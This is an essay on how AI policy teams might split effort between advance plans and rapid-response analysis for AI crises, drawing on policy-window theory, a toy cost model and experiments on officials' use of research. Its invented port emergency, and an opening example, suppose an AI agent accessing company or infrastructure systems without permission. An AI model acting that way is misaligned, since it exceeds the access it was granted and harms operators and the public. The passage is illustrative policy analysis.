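# Advance Policy Plans or Rapid Analysis: How to Prepare for AI Crisis Moments

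## What the two approaches are and what counts as using them

An *AI crisis moment* is a short period when an event involving artificial intelligence makes senior decision-makers treat AI policy as urgent. For example, AI agents might break into a company's network, or a new model might turn out to be far more dangerous than its developer expected. Governments may then take steps within days that they would have refused a month earlier. Researchers who want to help can prepare in two ways. They can write plans and draft policies beforehand, or keep watch for such an event and analyse it for officials once it comes.

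A small policy team has to decide how to divide its time between writing plans in advance and staying free to respond to events. Suppose it has five people and funding for a year. If all five write plans, by December they will have a draft bill, some treaty clauses and a list of tasks for the first day of an emergency, but the actual event may make any of these irrelevant. If they all stay free for events instead, they can answer an official's question overnight but will have little to offer when the official asks for legal text. Most teams will split the year somehow. The right split depends on what officials have used in past crises, which is surprisingly hard to find out.

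### What each approach produces

In political science, a *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event that draws public and official attention to a problem. A *policy window* is a limited time in which a policy change that politics had blocked becomes possible. The second term is John Kingdon's. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarises his account of policy-making as three independent streams. A focusing event can occur without opening a policy window, as when a disaster holds everyone's attention for a fortnight but blocked bills still cannot pass.

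*Shelf-ready work* is policy research finished before the event, in a form that officials can adopt quickly. It includes *blueprints*, which are detailed policy designs that do not depend on one particular event. OpenAI has a blueprint for federal regulation of frontier AI, and its chief global affairs officer urged Congress to adopt it in September 2026 in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed, some of which OpenAI had not previously endorsed. He attributes the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities and mentions no change in the bills. For treaties, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, recommends modular "off-the-shelf" frameworks, with red lines that states agree in advance.

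A *contingency plan* is a narrower kind of plan that lists actions to take if a named event or trigger occurs. The term has a military history, and Army War College's *Contingency Plans* describes such plans as ones that commanders prepare for a potential crisis under non-crisis conditions. The least detailed may be just a briefing or a memorandum with several courses of action.

*Rapid-response analysis* is the monitoring, short-range forecasting, investigation and advice that a team produces during an event or just after it. Typical products are a weekly risk brief (the forecasting group Sentinel publishes one, with probabilities), a single estimate of how likely an attack is to spread, or a two-page memo written overnight. Some rapid-response analysis looks just like a blueprint. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* was part of a response to an open letter in which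 employees of AI companies asked governments to "pace" frontier development. It counts as rapid-response analysis for that letter, but it will already be available as a blueprint when the next event happens.

People who favour advance plans worry that governments in a crisis will adopt a poor policy if no better one is ready. *We should prepare a playbook for the day after a warning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a rule that strictly limits the deployment of AI models but lets companies keep training them at full speed. One commenter disagreed, arguing that limits on deployment would cut revenue and therefore investment, which might slow training too. A team would do better to have that argument before an emergency begins.

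Some doubt that anyone can write enough advance plans. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a crisis simulation after which a participant, Peter Huang, remarked that no plan or manual existed for any of the contingencies and that it seemed impossible to develop a comprehensive one. Sempere and Sur (2024) add in their *Sentinel funding memo* that institutions planning for specific scenarios can only plan within the range of opinion that is respectable in calm times, which shifts in a crisis.

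The armed forces faced this choice before AI policy existed, and they no longer distinguish sharply between the two approaches. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* (2017) dropped the separate terms "deliberate" and "crisis action" planning because both use the same processes. Even a team with a good plan needs someone free to change it. According to the version of joint doctrine in The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning*, planners must modify a contingency plan to fit conditions when they carry it out, and can adapt an approved plan if it closely resembles the emerging scenario.

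### One invented event

Suppose the scheduling software at three American container ports stops working at six on a Tuesday morning. Nobody knows it yet, but the cause is an AI agent that a logistics firm uses to maintain its code. The agent has accessed systems without permission.

By nine o'clock a monitoring team has seen the local news reports and alerted the officials on its list. The team estimates a 25 per cent chance that an AI system is responsible and a 10 per cent chance that more ports will fail within two days. At this point an estimate is about all an outsider can offer. The plans remain unused because nobody can say which of them applies.

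At two in the afternoon, the agent's developer recognises its product in the logs and phones the government. Whether the law requires it to call depends on the jurisdiction. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on emergency preparedness, counts three that require AI incident reports (California, New York and the EU), and adds that no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous threshold. From this call onwards, a contingency plan can help if its trigger fits the incident and somebody in the building has a copy. Its first page lists the day's tasks: tell the developer to preserve the logs, find out which other customers run the same agent, and choose one person to speak to the press. An official who knows the plan can start on it in minutes, but if it sits unread on a think tank's website, somebody must first find it, read it and vouch for it, which takes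 the rest of the day.

That evening, a deputy secretary wants to know what happened and what the options are. The rapid-response team writes through the night and sends her a two-page memo by seven on Wednesday morning. No plan written in advance could have supplied this memo, because half of it covers what investigators do not yet know.

By Friday she wants something to sign. One paragraph of one blueprint is useful here, after government lawyers have checked that a legal power exists to back it. In the second week, investigators find that the logistics firm had given the agent administrator rights by mistake. A draft bill from the previous spring, which requires licences for large training runs, would not have prevented this. Another draft, on agents' access to critical infrastructure, fits fairly well but needs a week with the legislature's drafters. A committee takes it up in week four.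 The treaty text goes unused unless a foreign government asks for talks.

By week ten, a budget dispute dominates the news. A careful study of the incident, begun on the first Wednesday, gets little attention when it is published.

Real governments have moved about as quickly. In June 2026, according to Lawfare, the White House issued an order on voluntary sharing of models before release. Less than two weeks later it banned worldwide access to Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and it lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. One window can include several decisions, which may have quite different origins, so one has to ask whether officials used a plan for each decision rather than for the response as a whole.

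### What a decision rested on

A decision in a crisis can rest on any of four things, and often on more than one.

1. *Earlier text*: a bill, blueprint or contingency plan that somebody wrote before the event.
2. *A prior institution*: a body, agreement or legal power that existed before the event and that officials put to use in it.
3. *Later analysis*: a forecast, investigation or memo from during the event or just after it.
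4. *Improvisation*: officials made the measure up on the spot.

Advocates of preparation tend to count earlier text and prior institutions, which both predate the event, together. They need separate codes because a research team can write a draft law in a few months but cannot set up an agency. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on the regulation of transformative AI, argues for building governing capacity now partly because it takes a long time to build. China has had such capacity for emergencies in general since the early 2000s. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a national framework that assigns responsibilities and requires preparedness, under a law covering prevention, warning, response and reconstruction. If Chinese officials used those powers in an AI emergency, we would credit the framework, even if a think tank had published a similar scheme the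 year before.

There is some reason to expect the second code to appear often. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude from case studies of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attacks and the Covid-19 pandemic that crisis-driven governance works best when it draws on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Chatham House likewise assumes, in its advice to states, that crises more often activate existing mechanisms than trigger new ones. If that is right, merging the first two codes would give the writers of plans too much credit.

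A measure should count as improvised only if there is evidence that officials improvised it. Failing to find a plan or memo is not enough, because the record may be thin. Without an account of how officials arrived at the measure, the entry should be "unknown".

### How good the proof is

*Uptake* means the use of a piece of work in an actual decision. Evidence of uptake comes in three grades, and the port emergency could produce all of them. A *documented trace* is something a third party can check, such as wording copied from the plan into the order, an email with the memo attached, or an official's own account of what was considered. *Resemblance only* means that the decision and the earlier work share an idea, with no known path from one to the other. An *advocate's claim* is a statement by someone who wrote or promoted the work that it was used, without independent evidence.

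| Decision | What it rested on | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday: order to preserve the logs | Earlier text and a prior institution | Documented trace: the order repeats the plan's wording and cites an existing power |
| Wednesday: other ports disconnect the agent | Later analysis | Documented trace: the deputy secretary forwarded the overnight memo with her instruction |
| Friday: temporary ban on all AI agents in ports | Improvisation | Documented trace: an official recalls proposing it in the meeting, with no paper before him |
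| Week four: the bill requires incident reports | Perhaps earlier text | Resemblance only: four think tanks had proposed the same |
| Week four: the bill exempts small firms | Perhaps later analysis | Advocate's claim: a team credits its own memo in its annual review |

Scholars of lobbying have a similar problem and sort their methods in a similar way. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, distinguishes process-tracing, which follows a decision step by step; attributed influence, which relies on what people say about who had influence; and preference attainment, which compares the outcome with what a group wanted. He finds shortcomings in all three, though he thinks people can exaggerate the difficulty of measuring influence.

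A law's resemblance to a blueprint is weak proof that the blueprint influenced it. Preference attainment is weak proof for the same reason, since a group can get what it wanted without having done anything to bring it about. *Structural lobbying power* (2026) uses a survey of interest group leaders in eight European polities during the pandemic to examine goal attainment even among organisations that hardly lobby. The problem is worse in AI policy because many proposals include incident reports and outside audits, so a law that contains them will resemble many blueprints at once. Officials may also have influenced the blueprints, since sensible authors propose what they hear officials already favour.

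A mistake or oddity copied from a blueprint is stronger evidence that the blueprint shaped a law than a good idea the two share, because the law might have included the good idea anyway. In an invented example, a blueprint has a 10 per cent chance of having shaped a law before anyone reads the law. A law that drew on the blueprint would require incident reports 90 per cent of the time, and a law that did not would require them 60 per cent of the time. Finding the requirement multiplies the odds of influence, initially 1 to 9, by 90/60, or 1.5, which raises the probability from 10 per cent to about 14. If the law instead contains an odd numerical threshold from the blueprint, one that would appear in half of the laws that drew on it and in one in 200 of the others, the odds rise a hundredfold and the probability rises to about 92 per cent.

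Advocates' claims are often more sweeping than their evidence. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the blogger gabsherm argues that the content of crisis legislation in the US Congress depends almost entirely on proposals, relationships and trusted people already in place. The essay's examples are the 2008 bank rescue, the PATRIOT Act of 2001 and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. These examples may well hold up, since the earlier documents exist and anyone can compare them with the laws. Until someone makes that comparison, the essay alone supports only the lowest grade. Gabsherm also concedes that all three laws came out of relationships inside government, which makes them poor evidence for what an outside team could achieve.

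Another fault of the examples is that they are all successes. People rarely write essays about contingency plans that went unused because a different crisis happened. Three adopted plans would be much less impressive if another fifty had never been used, and unused plans are hard to count because some are confidential and others disappear from the websites of organisations that have closed. The essay does give a total for one of gabsherm's cases, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a US government body that made more than 80 recommendations. By the essay's count, roughly 80 per cent became policy over the next five years, but that figure includes every recommendation adopted in the period, whatever prompted its adoption.

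Uses of rapid-response analysis are harder to document than uses of advance plans. A plan is usually public and dated, so its uses are comparatively easy to show. An overnight memo is private, and if it persuades a deputy secretary to drop a bad idea, no law or order will record that. A fair search for uses of plans has to start from a list of the plans that existed before the event, while a search for uses of memos has to start with the officials and what they kept and are willing to tell.

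## What theory predicts: policy windows and a simple cost model

John Kingdon, the American political scientist behind the term *policy window*, studied why governments take up some subjects and neglect others. His 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, drew on 247 interviews from 1976 to 1979, according to SuperSummary's study guide to it. In his account, people who prepare have an advantage. But he based that account on an older model of how organisations choose, and that model gives a reason to worry about what those people have prepared.

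### Three streams

Kingdon treated noticing a problem, working out the options, and choosing one as separate streams that can run in any order, as Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*. He rejected the textbook picture of government, in which civil servants work out the options after a minister notices a problem, and the minister then picks the best one.

The problem stream consists of the many problems that compete for officials' attention. Officials take only a few seriously, for reasons that have little to do with objective importance. A worsening statistic, complaints about an existing programme or a sudden disaster can each draw their attention to a problem. A disaster is more likely to hold their attention when it confirms a worry they already had.

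In Kingdon's policy stream, specialists such as researchers, congressional staff, budget officials and interest-group analysts produce proposals whether or not anybody has asked for them. They try ideas out on each other over lunch, in papers and at hearings, then revise them and try again. Kingdon called this process "softening up", and he says it often takes years in the extracts from his book reproduced in *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. The proposals that survive tend to look technically workable, fit the specialists' values and have a tolerable cost. They also need some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians.

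The politics stream covers whether the people in power want to act. Politicians sometimes change their minds because they sense a shift in the national mood. In many cases, though, the motive to act comes only with a change of government or of the balance in Congress.

A window opens when high attention, a workable proposal and willing politicians coincide. In Kingdon's account, *policy entrepreneurs* bring these together. They are politicians, leaders of interest groups and others with the knowledge, persistence and luck to attach a favourite proposal to a problem that has just become urgent. Cairney and Zahariadis write that most windows close before anyone manages this.

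The case for advance work follows from the different speeds of the streams. Attention can shift in a day, while softening up can take years, so a major proposal started on the day of the event will usually come too late. In the invented port emergency, a committee could take up the bill on AI agents in week four only because somebody had already drafted it. Cairney and Zahariadis add that officials may keep attending to a problem only if they know a solution exists. If so, a finished proposal can help hold a window open.

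The economist Milton Friedman made a similar point in the 1982 preface to his *Capitalism and Freedom*, which *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) quotes. When a crisis occurs, he wrote, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought his own side's basic function was to develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until they became politically feasible. Friedman was promoting his own programme, and he offered no count of crises to support his claim. The claim should also worry planners, because if officials use whatever ideas are available, they will adopt bad ones as readily as good ones.

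Later work on Kingdon's theory weakens the case for finished drafts in particular. Kingdon set out to explain how subjects reach the agenda, and many that reach it never become law. Brookings describes a version with two windows, an *agenda window* in which a problem is matched with a proposal and a *decision window* in which politicians bargain over adopting it. In Øvald's 2024 revision, the first window produces only a commitment to act, and the completed proposal comes later. If AI crises follow this pattern, officials will promise something in the first few days and settle the details over the following weeks, which gives an analyst who started from nothing time to contribute.

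Kingdon's theory also implies that a document has little value by itself. A draft law has not gone through softening up if nobody outside its author's office has argued over it, however complete its clauses. gabsherm applies this to AI, holding that good proposals already exist but that advocates lack years of contact with the legislative staff who do the drafting, and lack proposals that those staff have seen before and that are short enough to anchor a negotiation. The essay presents this as a hypothesis for a series of posts to test, so it is better read as a consequence of Kingdon's theory than as further evidence for it.

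### Which events open a window

Kingdon defined focusing events loosely, and Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, made the definition precise enough for researchers to measure them. His *potential* focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms an identifiable place or community, or suggests that greater harm to one is possible, and officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. The word "potential" matters because, as Petridou, Sparf and colleagues note in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, nobody can know in advance whether an event will have much effect on the agenda.

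AI incidents may often not meet Birkland's last condition. In the port emergency, officials learned about the AI agent from its developer, and the public could have waited days or weeks to find out.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), a study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most focusing events change which issues dominate a policy field. They can also lead interest groups to mobilise, and groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. According to Brookings' summary of Birkland's work, how far an event changes the agenda depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the event's causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to act. Rapid analysis can clarify the causes, but organised groups take longer to build, so the last condition favours people who started earlier.

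An event may dominate the agenda without changing the law. School shootings, for example, capture attention but seldom lead to policy change, partly because rival advocates flood the debate with their own versions of the problem (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). The Exxon Valdez oil spill, by contrast, broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *During Disaster* also warns against reading too much into a new law, since many laws that follow disasters just give existing institutions more money without any review of whether they work.

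### Answers looking for questions

Kingdon took his streams from *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972), which developed its model from studies of universities. The model describes organisations with inconsistent goals, methods their own members do not understand, and participants who come and go. It treats each occasion for a decision as a can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have to hand. A solution, in this account, is somebody's product, such as the computer, which the paper calls "an answer actively looking for a question".

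A think tank also has a product to sell, so after an AI emergency it has a strong incentive to argue that its blueprint answers that emergency. An official who needs something to sign by Friday has some reason to believe it. In the port case, she might well have signed up to the irrelevant bill on licences for training runs. Petridou and colleagues cite a more serious example. George W. Bush and Dick Cheney used the political climate after the September 11 attacks to argue that Saddam Hussein had firm links to al-Qaeda, and the invasion of Iraq followed. A loose fit between solution and problem can also do good, as when policy entrepreneurs used the closer coordination of health agencies during Covid-19 to start new treatment services for drug addiction.

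Cohen and colleagues also simulated their model on a computer. An organisation with ten decision-makers faces ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. In each period, every decision-maker works on whichever available choice is closest to completion, and every problem attaches to a choice by the same rule. The organisation makes a choice once decision-makers have spent enough energy on it to cover all the problems attached to it. It can also decide by "oversight", quickly and before any problem attaches to the choice, or by "flight", after the problems have moved to another choice.

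Across 324 combinations of structure, workload and timing, only 40 per cent of choices resolved a problem. On average the organisation made nine of its ten choices but left 12.3 of its twenty problems unsolved. Under a light workload 55 per cent of choices resolved problems, compared with 30 per cent under a moderate load and 36 per cent under a heavy one. Important choices were less likely to resolve problems than unimportant ones. Organisations with a hierarchy made 86 per cent of their important early choices by flight or oversight, compared with 54 per cent of their unimportant early choices.

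The simulation does not test the claim that matters most to planners, that ready solutions get attached to problems they do not fit, even though its overloaded organization, making important decisions that solve nothing, may resemble a government in a crisis. The verbal theory has a stream of distinct solutions. The program replaces that stream with a single number, fixed at 0.6, for how much of people's effort turns into results, and it never matches a particular solution to a particular problem. The claim about misfitting solutions therefore rests on the university studies and the theory's own argument.

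### Leicht's objections

*Against Wake-Up Calls*, by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, is the most thorough attack on waiting for a crisis. It opens with the Maginot Line. German rhetoric in the early 1930s alarmed the French defence establishment into speeding up work on its border fortifications, which could have repelled an infantry assault like those of the First World War. The French carried out their plan, but in 1940 the Germans attacked differently, sending motorised forces round the fortifications through the Ardennes.

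He doubts that rapid AI progress will reliably produce political shocks. Safeguards may stop amateurs but leave gaps for dedicated groups, in which case the first serious misuse would be large, and no smaller harms would have warned the public. Job losses may come as slightly fewer openings for each year's graduates, with no single month bad enough to make headlines. This weakens the case for both approaches, especially rapid analysis. Rapid analysis and contingency plans are useful only if an event occurs, but a government can adopt a blueprint without one, because it has changed its mind or its leader.

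In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone describes how official interest in AI safety fell between the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and the Paris AI Action Summit in early 2025. She thinks changes inside governments could revive it, as could an incident. She recommends preparing blueprints for regulation that is politically impossible today. In the meantime, she suggests that advocates keep making the case for AI safety and pursue measures that also serve governments' existing goals, such as better monitoring of AI capabilities.

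DeLeo and colleagues offer another reply, although they were writing about disease. When statistics worsen quickly enough, they can put a problem on the agenda much as a sudden disaster does, as happened with swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. Job losses might do the same if they sped up sharply. The White House's ban on worldwide access to Mythos in June 2026 shows that governments can act suddenly on AI, but it is unclear how often they will.

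Near-misses are harder to plan for. For example, a developer's tests might catch a dangerous model before release, or a suspicious seller might refuse an AI agent's order for pathogens. Leicht expects few such cases to make national news, so officials may get no warning they recognise if AI disasters become steadily more likely without any small ones occurring first. A contingency plan that takes effect only after a catastrophe would not be triggered by any of these cases. Birkland's definition includes events that only reveal a possible harm, as long as officials and the public hear of them. Analysts therefore need to document near-misses and show how close they came to causing harm.

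Leicht's strongest argument for rapid work is that attribution, or finding out whether AI contributed to a harm, can be slow. An AI-assisted cyberattack may look like the work of unusually capable ordinary criminals. Its victims first see failed systems and ransom demands, and questions about the attackers' methods come much later, if at all. Pathogens also spread faster than information about their origin. By his account, serious discussion of a laboratory origin for Covid-19 began only years into the pandemic. By the time a commission reports that AI played a part, the government will have tightened cybersecurity rules or bought vaccines, and the window for AI policy will have closed.

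He therefore wants policy organisations to invest much more in identifying which harms, from small crimes to catastrophes, originate with AI. Advance plans also need this work. A plan for AI-enabled attacks depends especially on fast attribution, because an official has no reason to open it unless she knows she is facing such an attack. Until the cause is known, short-range forecasters such as Sentinel can estimate the probability that AI was involved, though few governments would base a law on that estimate.

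The strongest objection to advance plans is that the first shock may concern an issue they don't cover. Developers work hardest to prevent the largest harms, so what gets past them may be fairly minor, such as a deepfake of a senior policymaker that sets off a stock market panic. Which events become shocks also depends on luck in the news cycle. Leicht considers the release of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model a marginal technical event that the media exaggerated. A plan to address AI-assisted bioweapons is no help when public attention is on deepfakes. Analysts can at least study whatever has happened, but officials may not listen to them either. Leicht expects that after a wave of job losses, officials would call unions and employers, some of whom blame frontier AI experts for the problem.

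Some evidence suggests that the issue does matter. Brookings reports a 2024 study by Schiff, which found that public attention to AI on social media influenced the congressional agenda when people discussed the economy but not when they discussed ethics. Leicht's remedy is to build coalitions early with groups that frontier AI advocates have neglected, including unions and AI ethicists. Planners can also write bills in separable parts, as Chatham House recommends for treaties, so that an audit clause from a bioweapons bill can be reused in a deepfake bill.

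Finally, Leicht thinks advocates may get only one chance. When a politician first asks her staff what they think about AI, the staff take positions, and after that there are drafts and laws to defend. A later event may then change little, even if it bears directly on the largest risks. If he is right, it would help to have something ready for the first event, even a minor one. Pushing through a badly fitting plan would also be a mistake, since the government may find it hard to replace.

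Research on disasters gives him less support than one might expect. DeLeo and colleagues report that windows open as experience with a problem accumulates, which can include the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions, and that one-off events tend not to open them. That finding comes from work on floods, which pose roughly the same problem each time, whereas an AI system two years from now may pose a different one. Later events may also get less attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compared Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, and found significantly less public interest in the later two groups. The paper attributes this to an excess of information and political polarisation, but search data cannot establish that cause. They also measure what the public looked up, which may differ from what officials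 were working on.

### An illustration with assumed numbers

A small model shows how these arguments trade off. Suppose a team can spend a year either writing one plan or preparing for rapid analysis. The numbers below are all unmeasured assumptions, used to illustrate the comparison.

- Value of a plan = (chance of its event) × (fit) × (freshness) × (chance it reaches a decision-maker) × (gain)
- Value of rapid analysis = (chance of any event) × (chance it arrives in time) × (relative quality) × (reach) × (gain)

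*Fit* is the chance that the plan's measures suit the actual event. *Freshness* is the share of the plan's value that remains when the event happens, after changes in the technology and the law. *Relative quality* is the quality of a memo written in days relative to that of a fresh plan that fits. *Reach* is the chance that the memo gets to someone with the power to act, and *gain* is the benefit of a better decision, which is the same in both lines.

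If the plan has a 0.3 chance of its event occurring, a fit of 0.6, freshness of 0.61 and a 0.3 chance of reaching a decision-maker, its expected value is 0.033 of the gain. If rapid analysis has a 0.5 chance of some event occurring, a 0.3 chance of arriving in time, a relative quality of 0.5 and the same 0.3 chance of reaching a decision-maker, its expected value is 0.0225 of the gain. The plan's expected value is nearly 50% higher, but both values are small, so a sensible team may well get no result from a year's work whichever option it picks.

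The ranking reverses when fit falls below about 0.41. That is not far below 0.6, given that planners choose their own scenarios and may overestimate how well they fit.

A plan that loses 39 per cent of its remaining value every year has a freshness of 0.61 after one year. At that rate, it loses half its value in about 17 months and falls behind rapid analysis at about 21 months.

Suppose policy windows close at random, after ten days on average, so the chance that one is still open after *d* days is e^(−*d*/10). The assumed 0.3 chance of arriving in time then corresponds to a memo that takes twelve days, and rapid analysis scores higher than the plan if the team can deliver in under about eight days. Greater speed helps only if the quality holds up, since a two-day memo that is half as good scores slightly below the plan.

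The formula also assigns zero value to a plan that does not fit. If the garbage can model is right, officials may adopt such a plan anyway, and it could do harm. Harm equal to half the gain would erase the plan's whole advantage.

| Change to the assumptions | Plan | Rapid analysis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0329 | 0.0225 |
| Fit is 0.4 | 0.0220 | 0.0225 |
| Plan is two years old | 0.0201 | 0.0225 |
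| Memo takes seven days | 0.0329 | 0.0372 |
| Memo takes two days, at half the quality | 0.0329 | 0.0307 |
| Chance of the plan's own event is 0.15 | 0.0165 | 0.0225 |
| A misfitting plan does harm worth half the gain | 0.0220 | 0.0225 |

The numbers are too rough to distinguish 0.0220 from 0.0225, so those two scores are effectively tied. The row with the 0.15 chance represents Leicht's worry that a plan will address the wrong issue, since it lowers the chance of the plan's own event but not of events in general. If shocks of every kind were half as likely, both scores would halve and the plan would stay ahead.

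Costs can also change which option is better. Suppose the gain is worth $20 million. The plan is worth about $659,000 and rapid analysis $450,000, so the plan is still better if it costs no more than about $209,000 more than rapid analysis. The plan's cost includes upkeep. If a revision at the end of the first year restores the plan to its original condition, it makes the plan worth about $257,000 more at the end of the second year, so the team should pay up to that amount for the revision.

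A second plan is worth less than the first. The team presumably wrote its first plan for the most likely event, which has a chance of 0.3, leaving a combined chance of 0.2 for all the others. Even if a second plan covered all of those with the same fit, freshness and reach, it would score 0.022, about the same as rapid analysis. This is one reason to expect most teams to do best with a few plans and some free time.

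The result changes most when the team keeps a plan and also has staff free to adapt it, as joint military doctrine expects planners to do. Suppose adapting the plan takes three and a half days, which gives a 0.7 chance of finishing in time, and raises fit to 0.85 and freshness to 0.9. The adapted plan contributes 0.048. If the staff finish too late, they can still use the old plan, and this fallback adds 0.010, for a total of 0.058. The staff who adapt the plan are worth about $503,000 on top of the plan alone, compared with $450,000 for rapid analysis without a plan.

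They can also adapt the plan to events it was not written for. With a fit of 0.4 and the same 0.7 chance of finishing in time, that brings the total to 0.073, more than twice the score of the unaltered plan. These figures don't subtract costs, and the team has to pay for both the plan and the people. The advantage also depends on adaptation being much quicker than writing from scratch. If adaptation took the full twelve days, the total without the extra events would drop from 0.058 to 0.044.

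To account for Leicht's point about attribution, the formula needs another term, the chance that somebody establishes AI's role while the window is open. If that chance is 0.5, the plan's score falls from 0.033 to 0.016. Investigators who raised the chance to 0.8 would lift the score to 0.026, a difference worth about $198,000 given the assumed gain. They would also raise the score of every other organisation's plan for that event, so no single planner has much reason to pay for them, even if planners as a group do.

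### Where the theory runs out

Kingdon's theory could fit almost any outcome. Whether or not Congress passes a think tank's bill after an AI emergency, an analyst can explain the result by whether the streams came together. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, argues that the flexibility that made the theory popular is also its weakness, and complains that most scholars apply it superficially. Others have tried to make it testable with measurable indicators for each stream. But a planner who reads that policy windows reward preparation still learns very little about how many windows do.

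Kingdon was also describing ordinary policymaking in Washington. Petridou and colleagues say that researchers know relatively little about how policy entrepreneurs behave in crises, and that few have studied it systematically. They distinguish fast-burning crises from creeping ones, and a theory that suits one kind may not suit the other. Advocates may have years to build acceptance for a proposal during a slow loss of jobs, but they have no time to do so during a port shutdown.

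The cost model wrongly treats its terms as independent when it multiplies them. A dramatic event makes officials more willing to act, but it also brings in competitors. Cairney and Zahariadis note that when major legislation looks likely to pass, many participants try to attach their favourite solutions to it, and gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists in the United States. The chance of reaching a decision-maker may therefore be lowest in the weeks when access is most valuable.

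That chance multiplies everything else in both lines. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.45 helps a plan as much as raising its fit from 0.6 to 0.9. No theory predicts its value for an overnight memo, or for a 60-page blueprint by people the official has never met, but researchers can measure it by giving officials documents and recording what they do with them.

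## Experiments and surveys on what officials do with research

Economists have given research findings to mayors, city departments and aid officials, then recorded what the recipients believed or did. These tests give an idea of how often a good document changes a decision, which was only an assumption in the cost model. None of them took place in an emergency or compared a plan written in advance with analysis written overnight.

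### Mayors who heard the evidence

Brazilian mayors gather in Brasília every four years for a training convention run by an association of municipalities. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) report an experiment with 1,818 mayors at the 2016 convention. They invited 881 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor explained what earlier trials of such letters had found, showed an example and handed out a printed summary. The other 937 mayors could attend anything else at the convention.

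The session drew 37.9 per cent of the invited mayors. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors who did not know which mayors had been invited telephoned the town halls and asked whether they sent reminders. In the uninvited group, 31.7 per cent did. Attending the session raised the likelihood of sending reminders by an estimated 10.3 percentage points, allowing for the possibility that keener mayors chose to attend. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points.

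The session persuaded about 15 per cent of the attending mayors who would not otherwise have sent reminders. Since most of the invited mayors did not attend, an invitation raised the chance of adoption by only about four percentage points.

The cost model's 0.3 chance of reaching a decision-maker looks reasonable beside the 37.9 per cent attendance rate. But the model then counts the full gain, as if everyone who read the document acted on it. If only 15 per cent do, the plan's value falls from about $659,000 to about $100,000, and that of rapid analysis from $450,000 to about $68,000. The plan is still worth more, but neither amount would pay for much of a team. Officials in an emergency may be easier to persuade than mayors at a convention because they need an answer within days, but they will also be hearing from many more people.

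The session came close to testing shelf-ready work, because it offered mayors a policy that others had already tried and a letter they could copy. It did not test speed, because the mayors had more than a year to act. Trust probably mattered too, since the mayors knew the association and the invitation named Columbia and Harvard. Hjort and colleagues caution that findings from a local think tank might get a different reception. The policy was also cheap, simple and uncontroversial, unlike a ban on AI agents in ports.

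The research did not rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well. If so, an overnight memo might lose little by leaving the evidence out.

A companion experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, measured demand for research. The officials had raffle tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result of a study on early childhood programmes. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw a result usually moved their own estimates towards it, though about a quarter did not change theirs. The experiment is evidence only about access to research, and it suggests that many officials will read research if somebody gives it to them.

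### What cities kept

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that city departments in 30 US cities had run between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message meant to prompt an action, such as paying an overdue bill. The results should have been easy for the cities to act on, because their own staff had helped run the trials on their own residents. Starting in 2021, the researchers asked every department whether it had gone on to use the new version.

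The departments had adopted the tested versions in only 27 per cent of cases, and success in the trial made little difference. Cities adopted 30 per cent of the versions that had a statistically significant benefit and 25 per cent of those that seemed to make things worse. Versions with larger effects were adopted more often (38 per cent in the top third, 17 per cent in the bottom third), but with so few trials that gap could be due to chance.

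Whether the city already sent the message mattered far more. The city kept the new wording in 14 of 21 cases (67 per cent) where a trial had reworded an existing communication, but kept a new communication in only 6 of 52 cases (12 per cent). In the other 46, it stopped sending anything. The gap between the two groups was 55 percentage points, while academics and staff of similar units had predicted 11.

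Whether a trial used an old or a new message was not random, so something else about the departments could explain the gap. But DellaVigna and colleagues found a similar gap for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send, and it persisted when they compared trials within the same city. They conclude that inertia is the most likely reason. A department already has people and a routine for sending an old letter, but somebody has to decide to send a new one. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and estimated that the session was more persuasive in towns that already sent some communication, although another model could explain that result.

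This evidence concerns prepared work and favours plans that amend something an agency already does. After the port emergency, an agency would probably keep a question about AI agents on an existing cyber-incident form, while a new AI incident office might never open. The evidence also supports coding prior institutions separately from earlier text, since a city with well-tested wording but no routine for sending it usually did nothing. But the cities made these decisions in calm times. A crisis is one of the few times leaders create new routines, so inertia may matter less then.

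The cities also adopted more when the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, 33 per cent compared with 19 per cent when that employee had left. The difference is modest for so small a sample, but if it is real, an outside team that relies on one friendly official could lose its audience when she changes jobs.

### How officials read an estimate

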